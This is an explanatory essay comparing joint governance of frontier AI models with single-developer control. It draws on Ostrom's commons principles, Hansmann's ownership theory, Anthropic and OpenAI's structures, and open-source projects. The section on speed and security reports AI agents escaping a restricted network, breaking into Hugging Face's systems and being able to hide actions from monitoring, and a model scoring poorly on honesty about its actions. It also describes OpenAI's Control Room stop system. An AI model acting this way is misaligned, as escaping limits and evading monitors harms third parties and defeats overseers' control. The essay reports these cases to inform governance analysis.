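# Shared governance of frontier AI models compared with control by a single maintainer

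## What is shared when several parties govern one AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the largest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer makes one by collecting enormous amounts of text, code and images, training a model on them using thousands of specialised chips, and then training it further until it follows instructions and stays within certain limits. The result is a set of files containing learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who runs it.

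One company normally does all of this and has the final say, which makes it the model's single maintainer. Under joint governance, several independent parties (firms, states, universities or a mixture) hold binding decision rights over the same model. Most of the theory behind joint governance comes from the study of fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals that their users have managed together, in some cases for centuries.

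### Which decisions there are to share

Governing a model involves at least seven decisions. Several parties could share some of them and leave the others with one member.

| Decision | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Training data and goals | Which material the model learns from, which abilities the developer aims for, how much computing power goes in |
| Behaviour rules | What the model should refuse to do, and whose instructions take priority |
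| Release | Whether and when a finished model leaves the laboratory, and after which tests |
| Access | Who may use it, at what price and with which safeguards |
| Custody of weights | Who stores copies, on whose machines and under what security |
| Revenue | Who pays for training and upkeep, and how the members divide the income |
| Shutdown | Who may suspend or withdraw the model, and on what grounds |

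These decisions depend on one another, and most of them depend on who holds the weights. A member with a complete copy and its own data centre can keep running the model after losing a vote on access, and a shutdown order works only on machines whose operators obey it. Publishing the weights cannot be undone. If five members vote on behaviour rules but one of them keeps the only copy, they share control only in a limited sense.

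Rights over natural resources can also be held separately. In 1992 two political scientists, Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, distinguished five rights that people may hold over a fishing ground or a forest: to enter it, to take things from it, to manage it by setting rules for its use, to decide who else gets in, and to sell or lease any of these rights. A fishing village may hold every right except the right to sell, though many scholars had assumed that people who could not sell a resource had no property rights in it. A paying customer of an AI company holds the first two rights but has no part in management or in deciding who else gets in, which are the rights at stake in joint governance.

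### Open weights, consultation and regulation

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many parties can alter their own copies, but none gains a say over anyone else's. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, a taxonomy of collective arrangements for AI, describes a spectrum from closed to collectively governed models. At the closed end, outsiders can reach the model only through an interface that the developer controls. Gated release is next, with approved parties receiving the weights under contract, followed by open weights, which anyone may download. The model is governed collectively only at the far end, where people jointly look after it and the data, computing power and documentation behind it. A jointly governed model need not be open. Garrido-Merchán points to Indigenous communities that restrict the use of data about themselves, and counts this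 as commons governance because the community decides. A group that shared a frontier model might likewise keep the weights private.

Consultation leaves the final decision with whoever already held it. Every major AI laboratory now runs some form of consultation, according to an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*. The essay also reports a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which asked particular communities about narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. The planner Sherry Arnstein drew the same distinction in 1969, when she ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation up to citizen control, and called the middle ones tokenism. Participation in AI projects also tends to be concentrated in the design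 stage and to fade after launch, when access and shutdown begin to matter. But binding authority over a running system is expensive to organise. In Malawi, where the essay's research team is building a crisis-reporting system under community councils, the travel, translation and payments for governance meetings cost more than a typical AI development budget allows.

A regulator has binding power over a model but exercises it from outside. The European Union's AI Act covers many developers at once, and the people who build and depend on one model cannot rewrite it. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes institutions by who sets their rules. Owners set the rules of a firm, legislators set the rules that a regulator applies, and the members of a commons set their own. By that measure the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that gives researchers access to publicly funded computing power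 and data, is not a commons, because administrators decide who is eligible and how much each researcher gets. Governments can still help govern a model jointly, but they would need a vote on the model itself, whatever laws they also pass for the industry.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the classic argument against sharing in 1968. On a pasture open to all, a herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Suppose the animal is worth 1 to its owner and does 2 worth of harm to the grass, spread evenly over ten herders. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.2, and so adds the animal, although the group ends up worse off by 1. In general, with a benefit *b*, a total harm *c* and *n* herders, each herder keeps adding animals as long as *b* exceeds *c/n*, while the group gains only if *b* exceeds *c*.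 Every herder reasons this way, so the pasture fails. The usual conclusion was that someone must own the land or the state must police it.

Ostrom answered that Hardin had described a pasture without rules, and that real pastures usually have them. A commons in Ostrom's sense belongs to a defined group that makes and enforces its own rules. According to Acheson (2011), Ostrom compared lasting institutions, including common pastures in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, with failures such as fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia. Turkey also had successes, including one at Alanya, on the south coast. A growing number of net fishermen there had been crowding the best sites since 1960 and cutting off one another's fish. Over about 15 years, according to the SES Library, a collection of case studies at Arizona State University, they worked out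 a lottery for the sites, with a rotation that gave everyone the same chance at the good ones.

Laboratory experiments by Ostrom and two economists, Roy Gardner and James Walker, pointed the same way. They gave eight subjects tokens to divide between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return depended on the group's total investment in it. Game theory predicted that the group would put 64 tokens into the shared investment, though it would have earned considerably more by putting in 36. Subjects who could not talk to each other put in even more than 64. When the experimenters allowed conversation, subjects put in less and earned more, though nothing they said was binding.

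Ostrom found that successful communities shared eight general features, which she named design principles, rather than the particular rules she had hoped to find. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) collects field cases for all eight, and most of the illustrations here come from it.

1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users. Villages with inshore fisheries commonly control fishing by keeping outsiders off their grounds.
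2. Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions. At Huayncotas in the Andes, farmers maintain the irrigation system according to how much land each of them waters.
3. Collective choice, so that most people under the rules can take part in changing them. Groups of water users in Japan's Nishikanbara district revise their own daily operating rules.
4. Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them. Farmers in one Peruvian system irrigate one section of land at a time, in sequence, so everybody can see who is taking water.
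5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of a breach. Here the example is a forest: three communities in Maharashtra, India, had such penalties on paper, and only the one that enforced them strictly managed its forest well.
6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. The acequias, communal irrigation systems in northern New Mexico, still share water under agreements that local courts worked out more than a century ago.
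7. Government recognition of the users' right to organise. Turkish law gives a cooperative the exclusive right to fish the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon, as the SES Library records, and its members patrol the boundaries and decide which gear to allow.
8. Nested layers of organisation, where the resource is part of something larger. Many traditional irrigation systems have levels of organisation that follow the branching of the canals.

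Ostrom's eight principles can apply to resources other than water and fish. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns them into questions for groups that pool data. These include who may contribute, who may use the result, how the group should handle money, whether a penalty should depend on intent and harm, and which disputes belong in court. Nearly all of these questions would apply to a shared model with little rewording. However, the framework is a guide for designers and contains no evidence that groups with good answers last longer.

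### How well the principles hold up

There is quite a lot of such evidence for natural resources. Cox and colleagues searched academic databases and a specialist library at Indiana University, then followed the references in the studies they found. They ended up with 91 studies that bore on the principles, a third of which never mentioned them. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower score counted when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so the principles got less support from theoretical work than from field studies.

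The review's more telling evidence comes from 77 individual cases. The reviewers recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully and whether each principle was present, then compared the number of cases where the two matched with the number where they didn't. For clear boundaries around the users, 31 communities had them and succeeded, 22 lacked them and failed, and 10 broke the pattern, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. The ratio was highest for monitors who answer to the users, at 11.7, with proportional benefits next at 10. Collective choice reached 2.8, graduated sanctions 2.3 and nesting, the lowest, 2.0. Only nesting missed the conventional 5 per cent level of statistical significance. Anyone drafting a constitution for a shared model might notice that accountable monitoring and fair cost-sharing have better support here than voting. But the ranking is uncertain because many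 case reports did not mention every principle. The ratio for proportional benefits rests on 22 cases, and the one for user boundaries on 63.

A correlation also does not show that the principles cause success. The review cites a study of 95 forest communities in India where forests with hired guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. A correlation could just as easily overstate the principles' effect, since a community whose members already trust each other will find it easier to hold meetings and appoint monitors. Cox and colleagues recommend reading the principles as probabilities. They also accept that the list is incomplete; for example, cooperation is more fragile where members depend less on the resource. They leave open whether the principles hold for systems much larger than a village, which is one reason for caution about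 applying them to large firms.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the same cases to see which combinations of principles went with success. They counted eleven principles, since three of Ostrom's eight have two parts, and used a stricter standard of success that required no ecological decline and no conflict or breakdown of trust among the users. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, and failures had 4.3. Among irrigation systems, 30 per cent of those with fewer than six principles succeeded, compared with 86 per cent of those with more than nine. No single principle was enough for success. The two parts of principle 2, rules that fit the place and contributions that match benefits, came closest to being a common factor. Both were usual among the successes and rare among the failures, whatever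 the resource.

Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information. The most successful combinations of principles changed depending on whether the researchers treated missing principles as absent or present, so no exact combination deserves much confidence. The broader evidence against adopting only some of the principles is more reliable. A consortium that adopts voting but skips monitoring and cost-sharing has little reason to expect a proportionate share of the benefit.

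### Is a model a commons at all?

All of that evidence comes from resources that can be used up. Economists sort goods into four named types by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether it is hard to keep people out.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to keep people out | Common-pool resource: a fishery, a groundwater basin | Public good: national defence, weather forecasts |
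| Cheap to keep people out | Private good: food, a car | Club good: a theatre, a private club |

Model weights are what economists call a non-rival good, because any number of people can copy the files without degrading the original. Copying therefore can't deplete a model the way overfishing depletes a fish stock or overgrazing depletes the shared pasture in Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons."

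Ostrom faced the same difficulty with knowledge, which also isn't depleted by use. According to Garrido-Merchán's summary, Charlotte Hess and Ostrom responded in 2007 by looking at the resources that support knowledge, which a group can exhaust. The systems that store and deliver knowledge get congested, and the labour that keeps it accurate and documented is limited.

The most obvious scarce resource for a frontier model is computing power, since a chip that is answering one member's customers cannot also answer another's or train the next version. Upkeep is scarce too, because each member would rather the others paid to test the model, repair its faults, guard the weights and eventually train a replacement. Public trust most closely resembles Hardin's pasture. A member that cuts corners on safety keeps the extra revenue, while the resulting scandal harms everyone whose name is attached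 to the model. With ten members, as with the ten herders, the one responsible keeps the whole gain and bears about a tenth of the loss.

Garrido-Merchán extends this reasoning to the whole chain of production and divides it into five layers that could be held in common: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation (benchmarks, documentation, software tools), and energy. Crossing these layers with Ostrom's eight principles gives a grid of forty cells, and any real institution covers some of them. A data cooperative, whose members pool their personal data and share the proceeds, falls in the data row and is strong on collective choice. A public supercomputing scheme falls in the computing row and is strong on monitoring but weak on collective choice. Garrido-Merchán rates the principle of graduated sanctions and the energy layer as the least developed, and describes the rating as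 a map rather than a measurement.

The case for calling a layer a commons is stronger for some layers than for others. Energy and computing power plainly run short, and benchmarks decay if nobody maintains them, because new models end up training on the test questions. The argument is weaker for weights. Garrido-Merchán correctly observes that the developer chooses how to release a model and that the community around it may have no control over that choice, but this is a point about power and doesn't identify anything that gets used up.

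The taxonomy's main claim is that sharing only one layer is fragile, because whoever controls an unshared layer can close off the whole system again. If several institutions pool their computing power but the resulting weights go to one owner, that owner controls the model even though the institutions shared the work. If open weights were trained on undisclosed data and run well only on a few companies' machines, those companies keep about as much power as before. Similarly, in joint governance, equal votes on release and behaviour matter less if one member owns the only data centre able to train a successor. The reasoning about leverage is convincing, but the claim has much less empirical evidence behind it than Ostrom's principles do as an account of which institutions last. The supporting examples are mostly only a few years old, and the ratings of their strengths are one researcher's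 judgement.

A more basic objection is that a closed frontier model belongs in a different box of the table, as a club good. The developer can easily shut out any user by cancelling an account, and one customer's use barely affects another's as long as there are chips to spare. Ostrom's communities had to come to terms with one another largely because nobody could easily keep others away from the resource. An AI company can, so it can charge for access, set the rules and change them without asking anyone, and users have no comparable hold over the company. Garrido-Merchán concedes a good part of this, classing gated release as a club good and saying that computing power tends towards enclosure because it is so easy to meter and deny.

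Garrido-Merchán disputes that the type of good determines who should govern it. In the taxonomy, an institution is a commons if its members hold the decision rights collectively, even if outsiders are easy to exclude, and several of the arrangements it covers, including data cooperatives, are open only to members. That seems right as a use of the word, since a lake is a common-pool resource whether a government, a company or a village owns it. But the definition doesn't show that the evidence for Ostrom's principles extends to AI models. That evidence comes from studies of forests, pastures, fisheries and canals, where people had strong reasons of their own to cooperate. A developer that can easily exclude others needs some other reason to let them in.

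The ability to exclude people from using a model also depends on who holds the weights. While one company has the only copy, exclusion takes almost no effort. If the weights leak or the company publishes them, exclusion becomes nearly impossible and the model becomes something like a public good. Joint governors who each hold a working copy fall in between. They can still keep outsiders from using the model, but expelling a member no longer stops that member from running it.

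## What are the arguments for and against control by one developer?

When a single company holds the only copy of a model's weights, its internal rules determine who can train, release or withdraw the model. But the company's managers, its directors and the people who elect the directors don't always want the same thing. Two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have also given some power to bodies whose job is to put the public interest ahead of profit.

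### Who decides inside Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic and OpenAI, managers decide what to train and when to release it, and the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders normally elect a company's board, with votes in proportion to their shares, but both companies have changed this. Both are also Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

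The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and they hold a special class of share that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for them to choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic said that the directors they had chosen became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The only publicly known uses of the trustees' power are appointments like this one. They can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to persuade the directors they had appointed to do it, or replace those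 directors.

Anthropic's founders control the election of the other directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an account of the company's listing prospectus, Founder LLC has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each of the seven founders has one vote in it, so four of them can direct that majority. Ordinary shareholders have the remaining 49.9 per cent.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds OpenAI's models. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Two states imposed conditions when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) agreed not to object provided that the nonprofit kept control. The California Attorney General (2025) signed an agreement under which the company's directors may consider only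 OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. On paper, this is a more direct power than that of Anthropic's trustees, who can only change who sits on the board.

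The Foundation's independence is less certain. At the time of the restructuring, the two boards shared every member except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who led the safety committee, who sat only on the Foundation's. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, argued that this overlap greatly weakened the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The committee has since gained at least one openly worried member. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

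OpenAI's history also shows that a board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive without being able to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 its directors, who had no duty to increase anyone's profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. Five days later Altman was back and two of the directors responsible had resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The staff had leverage because they could leave and take much of the company's value with them. Trustees who tried to overrule Anthropic's founders might face the same problem.

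Some other leading developers have no such body. Google's AI laboratory is a division of its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta.

### Speed, security and liability

The best recent example in favour of control by a single developer is OpenAI's response to an incident on 20 September 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a research model still in training had gained limited internet access through a fault in the network's address settings. During a training task that involved searching, it sent a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 28 September it also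 held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI needed no other company's consent for any of this. Pauses are expensive, and OpenAI had already written in August that tightening its research security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". While the fault remained unfixed, a consortium would have had to agree on who should bear such a cost.

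Central control also makes it technically easier to stop AI agents quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job that uses AI agents must have an approved safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the job is safe, and each job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room refuses the job's later requests, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. There is a delay because the software stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room itself fails, every request is refused.

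OpenAI put the check on the few standard routes that every request for output passes through, because its researchers' own code is scattered and changes constantly. Five members running the model in five data centres would need five such systems and five operators willing to comply with them. OpenAI has also added a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release, according to its November 2026 account of these measures, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

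Joint governors could match much of this speed by letting whoever runs the machines stop a job at once, then voting on whether to restart it, a decision that took OpenAI 11 days anyway. The need for speed is a strong reason not to put emergencies to a vote, but it has little bearing on decisions such as what to train next year.

Sole custody should also make the weights harder to steal. Suppose each organisation with a copy has a 2 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The annual risk of a theft is then 2 per cent with one holder and 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, with five. For *n* holders who each face a probability *p*, the risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. One careless member could make it much higher, since a thief needs only one copy. However, joint governance doesn't require five copies. The members could keep the model on one member's machines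 and vote on decisions about it, but they would have to trust that member to carry them out. A single developer may also store copies in several data centres, some of them belonging to cloud companies, so the real difference in risk is probably smaller than in this example.

A single developer is also easier to hold liable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control. If five firms had governed those models, each might have blamed the others' votes. Courts can deal with this by making each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss and leaving them to divide it. The firms could also set up a joint company to take on liability for the models, though victims would then depend on that company having enough money or insurance.

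### Hansmann on owners who disagree

A more general argument against joint control comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who asked in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) why investors own most large firms when workers, customers or suppliers could own them instead. Everyone who deals with a firm does so either by contract or as an owner. Contracts are costly when the firm can exploit the other side, for example because it is the only supplier or because customers can't judge the quality of what they buy. Ownership is costly as well, because owners have to supervise managers, bear risk and reach decisions together. Hansmann argued that ownership tends to end up with the group that makes the total cost lowest. If group *j* owns the firm, that total is

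*cost of ownership for j* + *sum of the contracting costs of every other group*.

Hansmann gave particular weight to the problems of deciding together, which grow when the owners want different things. The owners spend time negotiating and forming factions, and a majority may choose something bad for the group as a whole. Suppose three owners vote on whether to release a model this month. Two of them would gain 1 each, and the third, whose customers are hospitals, would lose 5. The release passes by two votes to one, and the group is worse off by 3. A single owner who received all the gains and losses would wait. The third member could pay the other two to wait, but bargaining takes time and each side has a reason to bluff.

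Shareholders mostly avoid this problem because nearly all of them want their shares to be worth more. Hansmann observed that worker-owned firms tend to succeed where the workers do similar jobs, as the partners in a law firm do, and that farmers' cooperatives tend to deal in a single crop. Anthropic's seven founders fit the pattern. They all left OpenAI to start the company and have stayed united for five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Deciding by majority vote is therefore unlikely to cause much conflict among them.

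The members of an AI consortium would probably have less in common. They could disagree, for example, about how persistent a model should be. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models at finishing long tasks but did worse on tests of whether it behaved as people wanted, including tests of honesty about its own actions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its instructions and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. A firm that sells coding agents and a public health service would set that balance differently, but a shared model can have only one setting. Each member could train its own version of the model, but this would leave less for them to govern together.

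Hansmann's theory can also support shared ownership. Customers sometimes own their supplier, typically where it would otherwise have a monopoly, as with rural electricity cooperatives in the United States. Firms that all depended on one frontier model might be in the same position. For now they aren't, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models of roughly similar ability and most customers can switch. Hansmann's theory also counts only the costs to people who deal with the firm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The theory leaves out such harm unless a court makes the developer pay for it, so an arrangement that keeps costs low for owners and customers may still be bad for everyone else.

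### Commitments a developer can rewrite

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied a model's safeguards to its abilities and committed the company to pause training if the safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the policy's terms, the board could approve changes after consulting the Trust, and nobody outside had to agree.

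Anthropic's reasoning is partly sound, because a pause by one of several leading companies would slow the field only a little. But the company already had well-funded competitors when it made the commitment in 2023. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can withdraw at that point. Anthropic's reasoning also partly supports joint commitments, under which rivals would pause together.

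Joint governors can also rewrite their rules, but some number of independent parties has to agree first, which makes both good and bad rules harder to change. OpenAI's experience shows why a developer might want to avoid that requirement. In August 2026 it decided that its safety rules were out of date and began to rewrite all of them, while tightening its research systems and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If it had needed the approval of four other firms, the old rules might have stayed in force longer.

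A single developer can still make commitments that it cannot easily withdraw, if it makes them to somebody else. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not for Private Gain, counts 20 concessions in OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general. OpenAI can't cancel these by changing a page on its website. They cover the structure of control in much more detail than how to train or test a particular model. Internal arrangements are easier to alter. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The *Financial Times* reported that it had done so in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. An outside member with a right to inspect the company could have settled the question quickly.

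### Errors that outsiders can find but not stop

The Straits Times reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its AI agents. A developer's mistakes can therefore affect many organisations that have no say in its precautions. Outside inspection helps to some extent. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

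In November OpenAI signed agreements giving METR and three other evaluators access to unreleased models, source code, training data and staff. Outsiders used to get much less access. Some senior people at the companies want governments to go further. In September, 22 scientists and other experts, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, called for auditors inside frontier AI companies, PYMNTS reported. But an evaluator who finds something alarming can only report it, and the developer still decides whether to stop. A joint governor with a vote on release would share in that decision.

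It is less clear whether joint governors would use the vote well. Partners who all earned money from the model would share the developer's reasons to release it. They might also know less about it than the developer's own researchers. At OpenAI, researchers' concerns led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A second opinion is most useful from someone with different interests, but Hansmann's argument implies that such a person is also the hardest to share ownership with.

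Concentrated power would be a concern even if a developer made no mistakes. Whoever controls a leading model can decide which rivals may use it, how it handles political questions and whose instructions it puts first. As long as several developers compete, dissatisfied users can switch to another model. Joint governance could reduce that competition. If the five largest AI companies governed one model together, more companies would have a vote on it, but customers would have fewer alternatives and may be worse off overall. Spreading power would require members from outside that group, such as states, universities or the people who use the model.

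### Wide shareholding under one management

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership without dividing management. Private companies would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Investors anywhere in the world could buy shares in these companies, and the host country's government would regulate them more strictly than ordinary firms. Other governments could choose to buy shares through pension funds or sovereign wealth funds.

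Bostrom compares open investment with a state project like the one that built the atomic bomb, in which a single government would decide everything. Under open investment, the company and its host government would both have to support a major step, so each could block the other. The plan also needs no large public budget and requires little from the companies' present owners, who would probably resist nationalisation.

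Some critics object that the plan would give enormous wealth to founders and early investors, who they think have made the world more dangerous by racing to build AI. Bostrom replies that governments could tax the gains heavily and still keep the rest of the plan. Managers might also divert money or influence to themselves. Bostrom points out that officials and heads of charities sometimes abuse their positions too, so the objection counts against the plan only if companies are worse.

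The more serious difficulty is that shareholders can receive part of the income with very little control. Anthropic's listing lets the public buy shares, but an investor who bought every ordinary share would still have less than half of the general votes, and the Trust would still choose most of the board. Bostrom's plan could require equal votes for equal shares, but then influence would depend on wealth, and countries whose citizens can't afford shares would have none. As Hansmann points out, shareholders find it easy to decide together because they mostly want a higher share price. Adding a million of them may therefore bring no new view about when a model is too dangerous to release. Wide shareholding does more to distribute the money from AI than to govern AI, except where states buy large stakes and vote for reasons other than profit.

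### Seats for staff and the public

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, starts from control by a single company and proposes ways to bring other people into a frontier AI company's decisions without breaking it up. Employees could have special voting shares, as at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks, where staff shares carry ten times the votes of ordinary ones. A rotating council of experts and members of the public could take up the most contentious questions and perhaps hold a seat on the board. This would extend the German system in which workers elect some of a company's directors. Juries of experts could score how serious a model's social harms are when the company's own tests give no clear answer.

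Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that employees may lack information, and that staff with large shareholdings can't always be trusted to put the public first. OpenAI's staff illustrated the second point in 2023, when they helped to reverse their board's decision while holding very valuable equity. A council seat on a board of seven has some value, because its holder can ask questions and see papers, but the other six directors can outvote that person. A purely advisory council would have even less power.

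Another proposal would give outsiders more power by letting an independent organisation hold a golden share, a single share with the right to block the company when it violates its mission in ways specified beforehand. The holder would take no part in ordinary decisions, so Hansmann's costs would arise only in the specified cases. OpenAI's safety committee already has a similar power to halt a release, but it belongs to a foundation whose board has largely overlapped with the company's. A golden share held by a university, a foreign government or a group of customers would be more independent, provided the company had no part in choosing the holder's representatives.

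The holder of a veto would also need to know when to use it. An outside shareholder with no access to test results would have to rely on what the managers chose to disclose. METR, by contrast, can look inside OpenAI but can't halt a release. The company's charter would have to grant both the veto and access to test results, and *Shared Code* notes that adding such rights gets harder with time because powerful investors and managers come to depend on the existing arrangement.

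## What does open-source software show about one maintainer and many?

Open-source software has a much longer record of shared control than AI does. Its developers publish their code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and strangers then send in corrections and new features. On GitHub, the most widely used site for such projects, the person who started a project decides by default which of these to accept. Some projects have since given that decision to a group. Debian, an operating system, began moving from a single leader to annual elections in 1997.

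### Benevolent dictators and steering committees

An open-source founder who keeps the final say is half-jokingly called a benevolent dictator for life. Linux still works this way, as does Zellij, a much smaller project. Zellij's founder makes the large decisions about money and partnerships after hearing objections, and can veto any group decision as a last resort. Other projects give similar powers to a steering committee of several people. At Crossplane, a tool for managing cloud computing, the committee sets the project's direction and decides how contributors become maintainers.

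Both examples come from *Governance in Practice* (Oliveira, Conte and colleagues, 2026), which searched 8,000 popular GitHub projects for files describing their governance. Only 54 projects had usable files, although a search by file name would miss rules kept elsewhere. The same job title often meant different work in different projects, and many maintainers reviewed code, planned releases and also looked after newcomers.

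Python, one of the most popular programming languages, switched from control by one person to control by a committee in 2018. Its creator, Guido van Rossum, gave up control on 12 July after a bitter argument over new syntax, saying he had never had to fight so hard for a proposal. The core developers compared several systems and chose a five-member steering council. They elect a new council after each new version of the language, and no more than two members may work for the same employer. Van Rossum won a seat on the first council.

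As dictator, van Rossum had rarely overruled the community. Sharma, Savarimuthu and Stanger (2021), in *Influence of Roles in Decision-Making during OSS Development*, studied 466 formal proposals for Python and 91,311 emails about them, up to the day he resigned. He decided 415 himself and let trusted colleagues decide the other 51. The researchers read the emails about the 248 proposals that ended in acceptance or rejection. Where the community had formed a collective view, van Rossum or his delegate followed it 99 per cent of the time. He also decided 25 proposals on which opinion was split, and another 18 by decree before the discussion had finished.

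The 99 per cent figure probably overstates his deference, because he helped form the views he later followed. He joined the discussion of 406 of the 415 proposals he decided, and sent more messages about them than anyone else. Still, his power mattered most in the minority of cases where people disagreed, which a council has to settle some other way, usually by voting. The emails end on the day he left, so they can't show whether Python has done better under its council.

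### What happened after data.table's reform

data.table is a package for handling large tables of data in R, a programming language for statistics, and more than 1,000 other R packages depend on it. Before its reform the project relied heavily on one core maintainer, who couldn't keep up. More than half of new contributions commonly went weeks without a comment or anyone assigned to them. Contributors discussed new rules in public from August to November 2023 and adopted them that December. The rules created separate roles for reviewers, for committers, who can merge changes into the code, and for the person who publishes releases. They also set out how to look for consensus and when to hold a vote.

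*Governance Matters* (Oliveira, Amoakohene and colleagues, 2026) compared roughly a year of activity before the reform with a year after it. The most striking change was in how long pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, stayed open. Those opened in the slowest month before the reform took about 860 days to close on average. Within a few months of the reform, the average was as low as 4 days.

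These figures exaggerate the improvement. A pull request opened in 2022 and dealt with in 2024 counts as a slow pre-reform request, whereas one opened in 2024 could have waited only about a year before the data ended. Before the reform, the average wait was already falling by 57 days each month, at least partly because pull requests opened closer to the clear-out had a shorter wait until it happened.

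The backlog of unresolved pull requests is better evidence. It had been growing by about 2.5 a month and then began to shrink by about 1 a month, a statistically significant change. The number of new contributors also rose, from around one a month to around three. A test found no significant change in their growth rate, but such a test could miss a one-time jump.

The survey is weaker evidence. It drew 25 responses, 17 of them complete, from a community of 38 active contributors. Nearly half of the 17 agreed that decisions had become more transparent and nobody disagreed, while 70 per cent were neutral on whether decisions were fairer. But eight of the 17 had less than a year's experience, so they had apparently arrived after the change they were judging. The few negative answers on roles and conflicts came from people who had been there for more than three years.

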